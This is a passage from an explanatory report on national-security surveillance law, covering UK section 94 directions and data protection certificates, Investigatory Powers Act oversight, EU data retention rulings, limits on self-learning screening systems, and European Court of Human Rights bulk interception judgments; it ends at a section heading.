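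The judges quashed none of the directions. The secret evidence satisfied them that GCHQ had taken only the kinds of data it had told ministers it needed, that the collection was necessary and proportionate, and that the Foreign Secretary had controlled its scope from about 2014. They also worried about the companies that had obeyed in good faith, and they could not say publicly which directions were bad. The Foreign Secretary had already replaced the old directions with more specific ones in October 2016, after seeing a draft of the first judgment, as an independent commissioner had recommended.

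That commissioner's review helps show what inspection can and cannot catch. He correctly objected that the directions were too broad. But he also reported that supporting papers specified the data and that the Foreign Secretary had approved each change, and the tribunal found that neither was always true. GCHQ had apparently compiled the relevant files for his review, but their contents were established only because a determined opponent pressed the case and the tribunal kept asking questions.

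The tribunal also considered whether the agencies could lawfully share bulk data with foreign partners, a practice they would neither confirm nor deny. Three members found the safeguards adequate, and two dissented for reasons given in a secret judgment.

Courts ruled against section 94 again after Parliament had replaced it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU law applied to section 94 directions and did not allow general, indiscriminate transfers of data to the agencies. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal accordingly declared the scheme incompatible with EU law in *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021).

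### Norman Baker asks for his file

Unlike a section 94 direction, a data protection certificate shields an agency from the people whose data it holds. The Data Protection Act 1998 gave people the right to ask an organisation whether it held data about them and to see that data. Section 28 removed that right, and most of the Act's other protections, where national security required it.

A senior minister could settle whether national security required the exemption by signing a certificate. The certificate was as conclusive as one under the 2018 Act and could be appealed on the same narrow test. A person suing for access could not reopen the question in that lawsuit. The certificate could describe the data in general terms and cover data not yet collected.

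Norman Baker, a Liberal Democrat MP, wrote to MI5 in July 2000 asking for any data it held on him. He then received a letter from someone calling himself "The Mechanic", who claimed that MI5 had a file on Baker connected with his environmental campaigning. MI5 replied that it held nothing about Baker in its staff, CCTV or commercial records, and that any other data would be exempt. It would neither confirm nor deny that such data existed. The Home Secretary, Jack Straw, had signed a certificate ten days after Baker's letter, covering any personal data that MI5 processed in carrying out its statutory functions.

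On appeal, Baker accepted that MI5 often needed to give a non-committal answer, perhaps in the great majority of cases. But he objected that the certificate let MI5 give that answer to everyone without considering whether a particular request could do any harm.

In *Norman Baker MP v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the decisive issue for the Information Tribunal was whether MI5 could be excused from considering each request individually. Some requests could plainly be answered safely. MI5 held about 290,000 files on individuals, of whom only some 20,000 might be under current investigation, and it already reviewed old files for release to the public archives. American agencies could also refuse to confirm that a record existed, but the tribunal found no support in US practice for letting them do so without looking at each request. It quashed the certificate on 1 October 2001.

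Quashing the certificate did not get Baker his file. When a certificate is quashed, the agency loses the minister's conclusive proof but can still claim the exemption, and the minister can sign a new certificate. David Blunkett, Straw's successor, signed one on 10 December. His written answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 19 December 2001 vol 377 cc491-2W* (2001) presents it as taking account of the tribunal's comments. In April 2002 MI5 gave Baker some data and refused to confirm or deny that it had more.

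The tribunal also quashed a certificate that Blunkett had signed to keep Home Office records from the data protection regulator. According to Out-Law News (2006), the High Court upheld that decision, but a new Home Secretary could still issue another certificate limited to the one case. These appeals made ministers write narrower certificates. That is a respectable result for an exemption that had looked almost unreviewable, but it depends on someone knowing about the certificate and caring enough to fight it.

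### The certificates today, and the 2025 changes

The Data Protection Act 2018 keeps the essentials of this scheme and adds a publication requirement. A minister must send each certificate to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, who publishes a record of it. The minister can withhold the text from that record if publishing it would harm national security. The Act itself sets no expiry date for a certificate.

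The 2018 Act also splits data protection into separate regimes for general use, law enforcement and the intelligence services. Where national security requires it, an intelligence agency can disregard nearly all of the data protection principles, every individual right, and the regulator's powers to inspect and enforce. The agency must still process data lawfully and keep it secure.

Police forces originally had only a restriction clause. They could restrict particular rights, such as access to a file, if this was necessary and proportionate for national security, but they still had to follow the principles. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this clause with a broader exemption, much closer to that of the agencies. A force can now set aside most of the principles and rights, along with the duty to report data breaches, if safeguarding national security requires it.

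Under the 2018 Act, if MI5 and counter-terrorism police shared a database of suspects, MI5 followed the intelligence rules and the police followed the stricter law enforcement rules for the same records. The 2025 Act also lets a minister issue a *designation notice* that puts the whole of such a joint operation under the intelligence rules, if national security requires it. The minister must consult the Information Commissioner first, the notice lasts at most five years, and a person directly affected can appeal.

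There is a sensible case for this, because applying two sets of duties to one database invites mistakes. But the change lowers the rules for police forces to the agencies' standard, even though police can arrest people. The five-year limit is better than anything in section 94, but it will only matter if somebody re-examines the arrangement when the notice expires, instead of simply signing another.

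### A minister, then a judge

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced section 94 with warrants. To collect communications data in bulk, an agency must apply to a minister, who decides whether the collection is necessary and proportionate. A *judicial commissioner*, a serving or former senior judge, must approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, to decide. Bulk warrants last six months unless renewed.

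Similar approval now applies to intercepting messages, hacking devices and holding bulk personal datasets. In urgent cases, the minister can issue most targeted warrants before a judge approves them, but the judge must rule within three working days. Parliament also kept a general power, the closest current equivalent to section 94, for ministers to order operators to take steps for national security. A judicial commissioner must approve those orders too.

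The test that judicial commissioners apply is less demanding than the word "approve" suggests. They start from the same principles of judicial review as in a certificate appeal when they review the minister's conclusions, though the Act requires them to take enough care to protect privacy. The main difference from Baker's appeal is that a commissioner sees every bulk warrant before the agency can use it, even if no one outside has heard of it.

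The commissioner's office also inspects afterwards and publishes annual reports. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) records just under 360,000 authorisations across all investigatory powers, with applications rising by 9–10% a year. Judicial commissioners refused few of the applications that reached them. Most authorisations never go to a judge, because officials in the commissioner's office decide routine police requests for communications data.

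A low refusal rate can't show by itself whether the judges are strict, because agencies that expect a strict judge will drop or rewrite weak applications, and a lenient judge will also refuse few. Errors found during inspections are better evidence, and the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* (2025) has a chapter on them. The Commissioner's office oversees over 600 public authorities, according to the prime minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). But the reports arrive late. The 2023 report came out in May 2025, nearly 17 months after the year ended.

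Inspection also still depends on agencies telling the truth. IPCO's *News* records that in September 2025 the prime minister directed the commissioner to investigate how false evidence had reached the High Court and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in the case of "Agent X". MI5 had told the judges that it had neither confirmed nor denied that X was its informant, but an officer had told a BBC reporter that he was. The new system had not solved the problem seven years after the tribunal caught GCHQ's mistakes over section 94.

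### Who can correct the tribunal

For most of its existence, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's decisions were final in Britain. The law that created it said that no court could question them, including decisions about its own jurisdiction. Privacy International challenged that clause after losing a case on hacking, in which the tribunal accepted that one warrant could cover a broad class of computers without naming each device or its owner.

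In May 2019 the Supreme Court ruled by four to three that the clause did not stop the High Court from correcting the tribunal's errors of law. Lord Carnwath, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that Parliament would have to use much clearer words to let a tribunal develop its own version of the law without review by the ordinary courts. Lord Sumption thought the words were already clear. He saw no threat to the rule of law in making the tribunal's decisions final, because the tribunal itself carried out judicial review.

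The ruling led to a 2021 High Court decision that the old hacking power did not authorise such general warrants, so the tribunal had been wrong on a point affecting a whole class of surveillance. By then Parliament had created a right of appeal on important points of law. Even a specialist court with access to secrets can read a security power too broadly, and until 2019 it was doubtful that anyone in Britain could correct such an error.

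### Easier datasets and the Apple notice

The agencies soon argued that the 2016 Act was too strict for some of their data. They needed a judge's approval to keep and examine bulk personal datasets, even those made up of public material such as podcasts, academic papers or videos from sharing sites. A university could train a language model on a public archive with far less paperwork. Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws for AI* describes the agencies' claim that people have little or no expectation of privacy in such public data.

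Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, endorsed a lighter regime, subject to conditions, and Parliament enacted a version of it in 2024. An agency head, or an official acting for them, can now authorise a dataset in which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy". A judicial commissioner must approve the dataset or the category it belongs to. Once a commissioner has approved a category, the agency can add datasets to it without further judicial approval.

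The agencies had a fair point about podcasts, but scattered public facts can become revealing once someone combines them. The agencies told the tribunal in 2016 that each of their datasets might be innocuous alone, that the intelligence value came from combining them, and that doing so could increase the intrusion. Assessing each dataset separately will tend to miss that added intrusion.

The 2016 Act also lets ministers issue *technical capability notices*, which require a company to maintain the ability to help carry out warrants. A notice can require the company to be able to remove encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one aimed at its Advanced Data Protection, a setting that encrypts cloud backups so that even Apple cannot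 read them. Apple withdrew the setting for new users in Britain and challenged the notice before the tribunal.

The Home Office wanted even the existence of the case kept secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025 and published the names of the parties. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a second notice, limited to British users' data. The tribunal had planned to hear the challenge in early 2026 on assumed facts. By the end of 2025 it had not ruled on whether such a demand was lawful, and Apple had not restored the setting.

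Under section 94, a minister alone could have issued the order to a company in Apple's position. Apple's notice needed a judge's approval, and the company could challenge it before a tribunal. But the judge approved it in secret, and the public debate began with a leak, as it had with the Verizon order in America.

### AI inside the agencies

Privacy International wrote about the intelligence agencies again in November 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that they are probably using AI to summarise and translate material, pick out key information and profile people. The evidence is mostly indirect because the agencies are outside freedom of information law, so the group drew on agency heads' speeches, police practice and what is known about other countries' agencies. Its *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* acknowledges that part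 of this is extrapolation.

The agencies use AI. In 2024 the then heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote that their services used it for tasks "from summarisation to ideation" and were training it to test the secrecy of their own operations. Privacy International reports that the British government allocated another £330 million over four years to a fund for dual-use technology, which may include AI. It is unknown how far the agencies use a model's output to decide whom to investigate.

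The group's legal argument, which is easier to check, is that national security exemptions let agencies avoid safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. The data protection point is strong, because the intelligence part of the 2018 Act restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, but lets an agency set this restriction aside where national security requires it. The human rights point needs more care, because Article 8 still binds the agencies, and section 94 collection first failed on that ground.

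The gap in the Investigatory Powers Act exists because its bulk powers are about obtaining, keeping and examining data. If GCHQ trained a model on a dataset under a warrant and deleted the dataset when the warrant ended, the model might still be able to reproduce some of the data. The Act has no express rule on whether the agency must delete the model too, or test it for errors before relying on it.

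Ministers have so far relied on the existing warrants, inspectors and tribunal instead of writing a separate AI law for the agencies. GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics commits it to fairness and accountability, and presents AI as a way of flagging material for human analysts to review. These commitments are sensible, but GCHQ wrote them for itself and nobody can sue over them. The commissioner is better placed to find out whether analysts follow them, since the agencies must by law give his office the information it needs. His inspectors could ask what happened to a model after its training data was deleted, though no statute specifies what should happen to it.

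## The EU Court of Justice and the retention of phone and internet records

On 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on section 94 and on French and Belgian laws that made companies keep everyone's phone and internet records. In the French and Belgian cases, nine governments had argued that EU law did not apply at all because the laws protected national security. The Court rejected that argument, but the governments kept much of the power they were defending, because a state that faces a serious enough threat may still order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time.

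EU law calls these records *traffic data* and *location data*, which together are roughly what British law calls communications data. The CJEU considers a profile built from them no less sensitive than the messages themselves, because it can reveal someone's movements, habits and friends.

### Two rulings about crime

In 2006 the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive, which required communications companies to keep phone and internet records for between six months and two years so that police could investigate serious crime. Ireland argued that the EU could not adopt the directive under its single-market powers because it was mainly a policing measure. The EU Court of Justice disagreed in 2009, because the directive regulated what companies did with data rather than police activity. Governments that wanted the directive had no reason to object to that reasoning at the time.

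In April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the CJEU annulled the Data Retention Directive as a disproportionate interference with privacy and data protection (González Vidal and Mildebrath, *Towards new EU data retention rules*, 2026). The directive covered practically the whole population, including people without even a remote link to serious crime. It did not limit retention to periods, places or groups likely to be linked to such crime.

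Annulling a directive doesn't repeal the national laws that carry it out, and many governments kept theirs. Challenges from Sweden and Britain reached the CJEU as *Tele2* and *Watson*. In December 2016 the Court held that states may not impose a general duty to retain data, and that police access to retained data needs independent oversight. The campaign group Access Now welcomed the ruling in *Victory! EU court rules that indiscriminate data retention is not permissible*.

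The 2016 ruling rested on the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of communications and requires companies to delete traffic data or make it anonymous once they no longer need it for purposes such as billing. But both rulings were about fighting crime. The CJEU had not yet specifically examined national security under the directive, and many governments maintained that the directive did not apply to their intelligence services.

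### When the state uses a company

Article 1(3) of the ePrivacy Directive excludes from its scope "activities of the State" in fields such as defence and State security. Article 15(1) lets a state restrict the confidentiality of communications to safeguard national security if the restriction is necessary, appropriate and proportionate. An order requiring a phone company to keep records for the intelligence services could plausibly fall under either provision.

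The nine governments relied on the exclusion, arguing that intelligence work is an essential function of the state and that the EU treaty leaves national security to each member state. France's Conseil d'État and Belgium's Constitutional Court, which had referred the cases to the Court of Justice, had both assumed that the exclusion did not apply.

The CJEU agreed with the national courts, and its reasoning had three steps:

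1. The exclusion covers the activities of state authorities, which are unrelated to fields in which private individuals are active.
2. The directive regulates what communications companies do with personal data. A company that keeps records or hands them over is processing personal data, even if a government ordered it to.
3. The restriction clause names national security as a permitted aim and sets conditions for pursuing it. If every measure with that aim fell outside the directive, the clause would have no practical effect.

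EU law therefore covers a duty on a private company even when the duty's only purpose is national security. The Court held again in WK's case that the treaty's sentence on national security does not change this. The CJEU's press release on the October judgments covers this question first, presumably because so many governments had raised it.

The directive does not cover measures that a state carries out itself, without imposing duties on communications companies. If a French agency picks up phone signals with its own equipment, it is bound by French law, including the constitution, and by the European Convention on Human Rights. If the prime minister orders a phone company to keep its customers' records for that agency, EU law applies as well.

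This result depended on the wording of the ePrivacy Directive's exclusion, which covered only activities of the state. The EU's 1995 data protection directive had excluded all "processing operations" concerning public security, defence and State security, whoever carried them out. In 2006 the CJEU therefore held that airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign government to fight terrorism fell outside that directive, even though airlines are private companies too. The GDPR, which replaced the 1995 directive, is closer to the ePrivacy wording, since its exclusion for fighting crime covers only processing by "competent authorities". A legislature could restore much of the result the governments wanted by rewriting the exclusion clause.

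Under this test, an agency that collects data itself escapes rules that would apply if it asked a company for help. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that took part in the case, argued that the directive should cover direct collection too, but the Court did not accept this. The gap is fairly small for phone records, because the companies hold them and an agency would struggle to get a year of everyone's records without their help. It matters more for bulk interception, at least where an agency can tap a cable without ordering the operator to help.

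### What national security means and what it justifies

Once EU law applied, the CJEU had to define national security. Its definition covers preventing and punishing anything that could seriously destabilise a country's basic political, constitutional, social or economic order, especially direct threats to society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

This is narrower than the aims of the French law before the Court, which included major foreign policy interests and France's main economic, industrial and scientific interests. Spying on another country's trade negotiators might serve those aims but would rarely prevent anything that could seriously destabilise France.

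The Court then ranked the aims a state might have. National security comes first, followed by combating serious crime and preventing serious threats to public security, with ordinary crime last. The more a measure intrudes on private life, the more important its aim must be. The Court had weighed American surveillance in a similar way in the *Schrems* rulings on transatlantic data transfers. For data retention, the ranking produced these rules in 2020:

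| What a state makes companies do | Aims that can justify it |
|---|---|
| Keep everyone's traffic and location data | National security, under a serious threat |
| Keep such data for chosen groups or places | National security, serious crime, serious threats to public security |
| Keep the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) behind every connection | National security, serious crime, serious threats to public security |
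| Preserve data they already hold, known as a "quick freeze" | National security, serious crime |
| Keep customers' names and contact details | National security, public security, any crime |

An order in the top row requires a serious threat and "sufficiently solid grounds" for considering that threat genuine and either present or foreseeable. The government need not connect any particular customer to the threat, because the threat's existence is enough to establish the connection. Each order must have a time limit and last no longer than strictly necessary, though the government can renew it if the threat persists. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat exists and that the safeguards are in place.

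The Court said that retention must not become systematic, but it set no limit on renewals, and a terrorist threat can last for decades. A government that can show such a threat every year can apparently keep renewing an order to retain everyone's records. The Court also didn't require the review to come before the order takes effect, although it did require this for tracking individuals in real time.

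### France and Belgium read the same judgment

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, hinted at its own view when it referred the case. It asked whether general retention should not be regarded as justified by the right to security and by the demands of national security, for which member states alone are responsible.

After the CJEU ruled, the French government asked the Conseil d'État to declare that the CJEU had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État declined on 21 April 2021, but reserved the right to set EU law aside if applying it would leave a requirement of the French constitution, such as preventing attacks on public order, without effective protection. It then found that the threat to France justified general retention for national security, and told the government to reassess that threat regularly.

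The Conseil d'État ruled against the government in part. It held that France could not require general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, and gave the government six months to change the rules. It also found that the commission reviewing the intelligence services' requests for data, which had only given advice until then, needed binding powers. But criminal investigators could still use a quick freeze to reach the records that companies were keeping for national security.

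A day later, Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled several provisions of the country's 2016 retention law, relying on the same CJEU judgment. Rojszczak argues in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data* that the Conseil d'État distorted the CJEU's position. That criticism seems too harsh with regard to general retention for national security, which the CJEU had expressly allowed. Even the quick freeze had some basis in the 2020 judgment. One passage seemed to let states freeze data that companies already held under a security order and use it against serious crime, although another required access, in principle, to serve the purpose for which the companies had kept the data.

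France put its new system into effect just before the six months ran out. The prime minister's *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021) cited a "serious and current" threat to national security and required companies to keep certain categories of connection data for a year. The prime minister's *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (2022) imposed the duty for another year in the same terms.

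Two people challenged the second order three days after it was signed. The Conseil d'État ruled on 30 June 2023, more than eight months into the order's one-year term. A review this slow can shape the next order, but it does little for people while companies are keeping their records under the current one.

In *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (2026), Mildebrath and González Vidal, researchers at the European Parliament, describe L. M. Landerer's criticism that France is "creatively exploiting" the security condition. The French public prosecutor has continuously affirmed a serious threat to national security since 1994, in effect making general retention the rule. The Conseil d'État and the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, both accepted the French approach. Landerer's criticism is persuasive, though it applies partly to the CJEU, which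 created a time limit that governments can renew indefinitely.

### Tighter in 2022, looser in 2024

Governments next argued that particularly serious crime could count as a threat to national security. The CJEU rejected this argument in April 2022, in a case brought by Graham Dwyer, an Irishman convicted of murder partly on phone records. It also held that police may not use records kept for national security to investigate serious crime, which removed most of the legal support for the French quick freeze. The Irish courts nevertheless upheld Dwyer's conviction.

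German companies had challenged a much milder law, which required them to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. An advocate general, who advises the CJEU's judges before they decide, wrote in November 2021 that the German cases showed "once again the concern raised in some Member States" by the Court's rulings. In September 2022 the Court held that the German law still required general retention, and that even a few weeks of such data could reveal a great deal about someone's private life.

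The looser ruling, on 30 April 2024, concerned a French law that let an anti-piracy authority match the IP addresses of suspected copyright infringers with their names. The CJEU had previously treated the retention of IP addresses as a serious intrusion that only serious aims could justify. It now held that states may require general retention of IP addresses even to fight ordinary offences, if the rules keep the different categories of data strictly apart so that nobody can combine them to work out details of someone's private life.

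Critics doubt that this separation would hold. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that Rojszczak thinks the Court paid too little attention to authorities' ability to combine data and draw inferences from it. The worry is reasonable because the same companies hold all the categories of data, and the protection depends on technical rules that few outsiders can inspect.

The Court may widen the exception. In September 2026 another advocate general, Maciej Szpunar, proposed extending the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). States could then require general retention for purposes such as fighting fraud or protecting networks, as long as a "genuinely watertight separation" prevented anyone from combining the data. He still advised the Court to rule against several parts of Belgium's 2022 law, which replaced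 the annulled one. The 2022 law required no such separation, and it sometimes let companies decide which data to keep and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating that month.

### How far practice changed

The rulings substantially changed data retention in some countries. Ireland now allows general retention of phone and internet traffic data only under a High Court order made on national security grounds, and for at most 12 months. Portugal requires a judge's approval before companies retain traffic and location data. Germany has stopped applying its retention duty, and Austria, Slovenia, Romania and the Netherlands have no general duty to retain data for criminal investigations.

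The change was smaller elsewhere. Italy in effect requires companies to keep traffic data for six years for use in organised crime and terrorism cases, and its highest court has repeatedly found this proportionate. That is hard to reconcile with figures governments gave in 2011, which showed that about 90% of the data police requested was six months old or less. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, says the "targeted" retention laws in Belgium and Denmark are general retention in disguise.

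The French case probably best shows what happened to the national security exemption. Companies in France still keep everyone's connection data, but the government must issue a public order every year that gives a reason and can be challenged in court. That is an improvement on Britain's section 94 directions. Yet the CJEU also gave governments a stronger incentive to apply the national security label widely, because national security is now the only justification for general retention of traffic and location data. Governments' own courts are mostly responsible for checking whether they apply the label honestly.

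French resistance was partly political. In a 2023 report from the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, one heading calls the basis of the case law contestable and another describes European states as disoriented. But the report also questions the common complaint that the judges didn't understand operational realities, since about 20 member states had explained those realities to the Court in its main retention cases.

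It's also unclear how much security the retained records provide. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that law enforcement bodies could not give reliable figures on how often such data had been decisive. A 2026 study of 11 member states found that crime fell after governments introduced retention, but with a delay of at least a year. This was probably because people felt watched, rather than because police caught more offenders. If so, a secret retention order would lose much of the benefit, which is an argument for openness that governments seldom make. But the study measured crime overall, so it offers little evidence about terrorism or espionage.

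### The Commission's plans

The EU has had no common retention law since 2014, and the Commission is considering a new one. It called for evidence in May and June 2025 and held a public consultation from 20 June to 12 September, according to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*. A paper from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, gave early 2026 as the expected date for an assessment of the options.

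The Commission had still not published that assessment by July 2026, when González Vidal and Mildebrath called the prospects for a proposal uncertain. Most governments had supported EU rules or been open to them, but at least one influential member state now had reservations.

National security is likely to be contentious in any negotiation. The 15 governments that answered a 2025 survey agreed that it should stay outside EU law, and they could try to write a broader exclusion into the new law as well as the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR. That would undo much of the private-company test even if the CJEU did not change its position. The European Court of Human Rights could still review the national laws, and some scholars argue that the CJEU could too, because retention duties restrict companies' freedom to offer services across borders.

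### Limits on self-learning systems

The October 2020 judgment also covered a French power to make companies run software over all their traffic and location data to look for signs of terrorism. The state chose the search criteria, but EU law applied because private companies had to carry out the searches. The CJEU allowed the power only during a serious threat to national security, with effective review and a strict time limit.

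The Court also required the software's models and criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. They cannot flag someone solely because of a sensitive characteristic such as religion or ethnic origin. The authorities must regularly re-examine the criteria and the databases. Because such software makes mistakes, a human must check each match before the state takes any measure against someone, such as tracking their phone in real time.

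In June 2022 the CJEU went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the collection of airline passenger records. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking details to a national unit, which checks them against police databases and against "pre-determined" criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. A state may collect records on all flights within the EU only if it faces a terrorist threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The Court also ruled that Belgium could not let its intelligence services use the records for general monitoring, because the directive permits their use only for the purposes it lists.

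The word "pre-determined" matters most for AI because the CJEU held that it rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. The judges were also concerned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the officer checking the match has little basis for judging it, and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court. That check matters because at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

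This clearly forbids a model that keeps adjusting itself as new bookings arrive, but how much other machine learning it forbids is open to argument. If an agency trained a model once, had officials approve it and then left it unchanged, the criteria would literally be fixed in advance. But if the model were a large neural network, the officials might not be able to say what its criteria were, and the Court's concern about opacity would apply just as strongly. The safer reading is that the agency must be able to explain each match, which is possible with many simple statistical models but not with most current large ones.

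The judgment interprets one directive, so it does not directly govern a model that an intelligence service runs on data it collected itself. Mildebrath and González Vidal list the treatment of self-learning algorithms among the questions a new retention law could settle. They also describe an option in which legislators would instead exempt automated analysis for national security from the EU's general privacy laws.

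## The European Court of Human Rights and German foreign surveillance

The European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope, so governments can't argue before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that their security measures fall outside it, as they argued about EU law before the CJEU. They have to justify each interference under Article 8. However, the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, lets governments leave national security out of its later AI convention.

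The European Court of Human Rights has spent more than four decades working out what a surveillance law must contain, but it has never forbidden mass surveillance. In 2020, Germany's constitutional court set stricter requirements.

### From *Klass* to *Zakharov*

A West German law of 1968 let the authorities open letters and tap phones to protect the state, and barred most people from challenging the surveillance in the ordinary courts. A parliamentary board and a small body called the G10 Commission supervised it instead. Five lawyers, among them a judge and a prosecutor, challenged the law in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). They could not show that anyone had tapped their phones, but the Strasbourg court heard the case because a secret surveillance law can affect anyone who uses the post or the phone. The US Supreme Court later ruled that Amnesty could not challenge a US surveillance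 law because it lacked such proof.

The lawyers still lost. The Court accepted that democracies need some secret surveillance, but required "adequate and effective guarantees against abuse", since a state could destroy democracy while claiming to defend it. It said a judge should ideally supervise such powers, yet found the G10 Commission independent enough to do so.

*Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) concerned the power of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, to search international phone traffic for catchwords. The Court rejected the complaint but set out six minimum safeguards. The law had to define the offences that could justify interception, the people it could affect and how long it could last. It also needed rules for handling, sharing and erasing the material. The Court had developed these safeguards for targeted wiretaps and did not discuss whether they suited untargeted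 searches.

When the Court decided *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* in 2015, Russian law required a judge's warrant for a wiretap, but the security service could bypass this safeguard. Phone companies had to install equipment that gave the service direct access to calls, and officers did not have to show the companies a warrant. The Court found a violation without proof that anyone had tapped Zakharov, the head of a publishing company. It held that a person may challenge a surveillance law that could affect them if their country offers no effective remedy. If the country does offer one, they must show that they are personally at risk.

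### What the law must cover

*Bulk interception* means collecting communications in large volumes and then selecting from them. Campaigners and journalists challenged the British system after Edward Snowden's leaks. A Swedish foundation had been challenging Sweden's system since 2008. The Court's Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, decided *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* on the same day in May 2021.

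The judges divided bulk interception into four stages. First, an agency copies traffic from a cable and stores it briefly. Computers then search the traffic with *selectors*, search terms such as email addresses, and discard most of what doesn't match. Analysts read some of what remains. Finally, the agency keeps the results, uses them in reports or passes them to others. Article 8 applies at every stage, but the intrusion and the need for safeguards grow from each stage to the next.

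Parts of the *Weber* list did not fit this process. An agency looking for unknown threats cannot name its suspects in advance, so the Court dropped the requirement of reasonable suspicion and required "end-to-end safeguards" instead. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must approve the operation at the outset. The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and independent bodies must supervise the work and be able to review it afterwards.

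The European Court of Human Rights (2021) then listed eight matters that national law must define clearly:

1. the grounds for bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept an individual's communications
3. the procedure for authorising it
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for sharing it
6. the limits on interception and storage, and the rules on erasing material
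7. independent supervision, including powers to deal with breaches
8. independent review afterwards, including powers to deal with breaches

Selectors were the hardest practical question. The Dutch government argued that having to justify them in the authorisation would seriously weaken bulk interception, and the British tribunal had called listing them in warrants unrealistic. As a compromise, the Court ruled that the authorisation must identify the categories of selectors, and that someone inside the agency must check and approve any selector tied to an identifiable person before analysts use it. This check matters because searching a bulk collection for one person's email address is similar to wiretapping that person.

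Like the CJEU, the Court doubted that traffic data is less sensitive than the messages themselves. It required the same kinds of safeguards for both, though the detailed rules may differ.

### Britain and Sweden failed in different places

| Safeguard | Britain, under its pre-2016 law | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approval | Missing | A special court approved each operation |
| Control of selectors | Missing in two respects | Adequate |
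| Sharing with foreign partners | Adequate | No duty to consider privacy |
| Deletion | Adequate | No clear rule for material without personal data |
| Review afterwards | Adequate | Inadequate |

In Britain, a minister alone issued the warrants. The warrants did not identify categories of selectors, and analysts could use a selector linked to a named person without prior internal authorisation. Parliament had already replaced this system with one that requires judges to approve bulk warrants, and the Grand Chamber did not rule on the new law.

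The European Court of Human Rights thought much better of Britain's supervision of warrants already issued. In 2016 inspectors examined 970 warrants, equal to 61% of those in force at the end of the year. Anyone who suspected surveillance could also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first being notified. The court called this "a robust judicial remedy". In the Swedish case, it reasoned that such a remedy could work better than a duty to notify people, which a security exception can easily make ineffective.

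Swedish law let the signals intelligence agency send material abroad whenever this served the national interest. Nothing required the agency to weigh the privacy of the people concerned or to check how the recipient would protect the data. The government replied that all intelligence services have an interest in keeping secrets. The Court rightly rejected this as a safeguard, since an agency can keep someone's messages secret while misusing them.

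The Swedish inspectorate had strong powers and could stop unlawful collection. But it gave the agency access to the cables and later examined complaints about the surveillance, so it could end up reviewing its own work. It also gave complainants no reasoned decision. CR-online's *EHCR, Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* records that the Court found unanimously against Britain's bulk interception regime. The Court found against Sweden by 15 votes to 2.

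### Did the Court give too much away?

The campaign group Big Brother Watch presented the British judgment as a victory. *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021), a Verfassungsblog article on the Swedish case, instead described a "grand normalization of mass surveillance". On this view, governments got permission to intercept communications without suspicion and only had to improve their paperwork in return.

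In his separate opinion in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque objected that the majority required the law to define the grounds for bulk interception but did not say which grounds are acceptable. He asked whether a state could use it to investigate the theft of a wallet and a phone, or to conduct industrial espionage. Three other judges supported most of the judgment but wrote that its requirements "do not go far enough".

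The majority answered that hostile networks now use technology that helps them avoid detection, and that states therefore keep wide discretion over whether to run a bulk interception system but have less over how to run it. Another reply to the critics is that the Court had already accepted bulk interception in 2006, on easier terms, so the 2021 judgments made a permitted practice harder to carry out. That reply seems right but incomplete, because it does not address Pinto de Albuquerque's objection. An independent body can reject an operation that falls outside the legal grounds, but it can do much less if the legislature has written those grounds very broadly.

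In the *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak* (2021), four judges also disagreed with the majority's finding that Britain had adequate rules for receiving material it requests from foreign agencies. They wanted independent approval in advance for this material too, because otherwise an agency could obtain from an ally what it would need permission to collect itself.

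### People abroad, and encrypted messages

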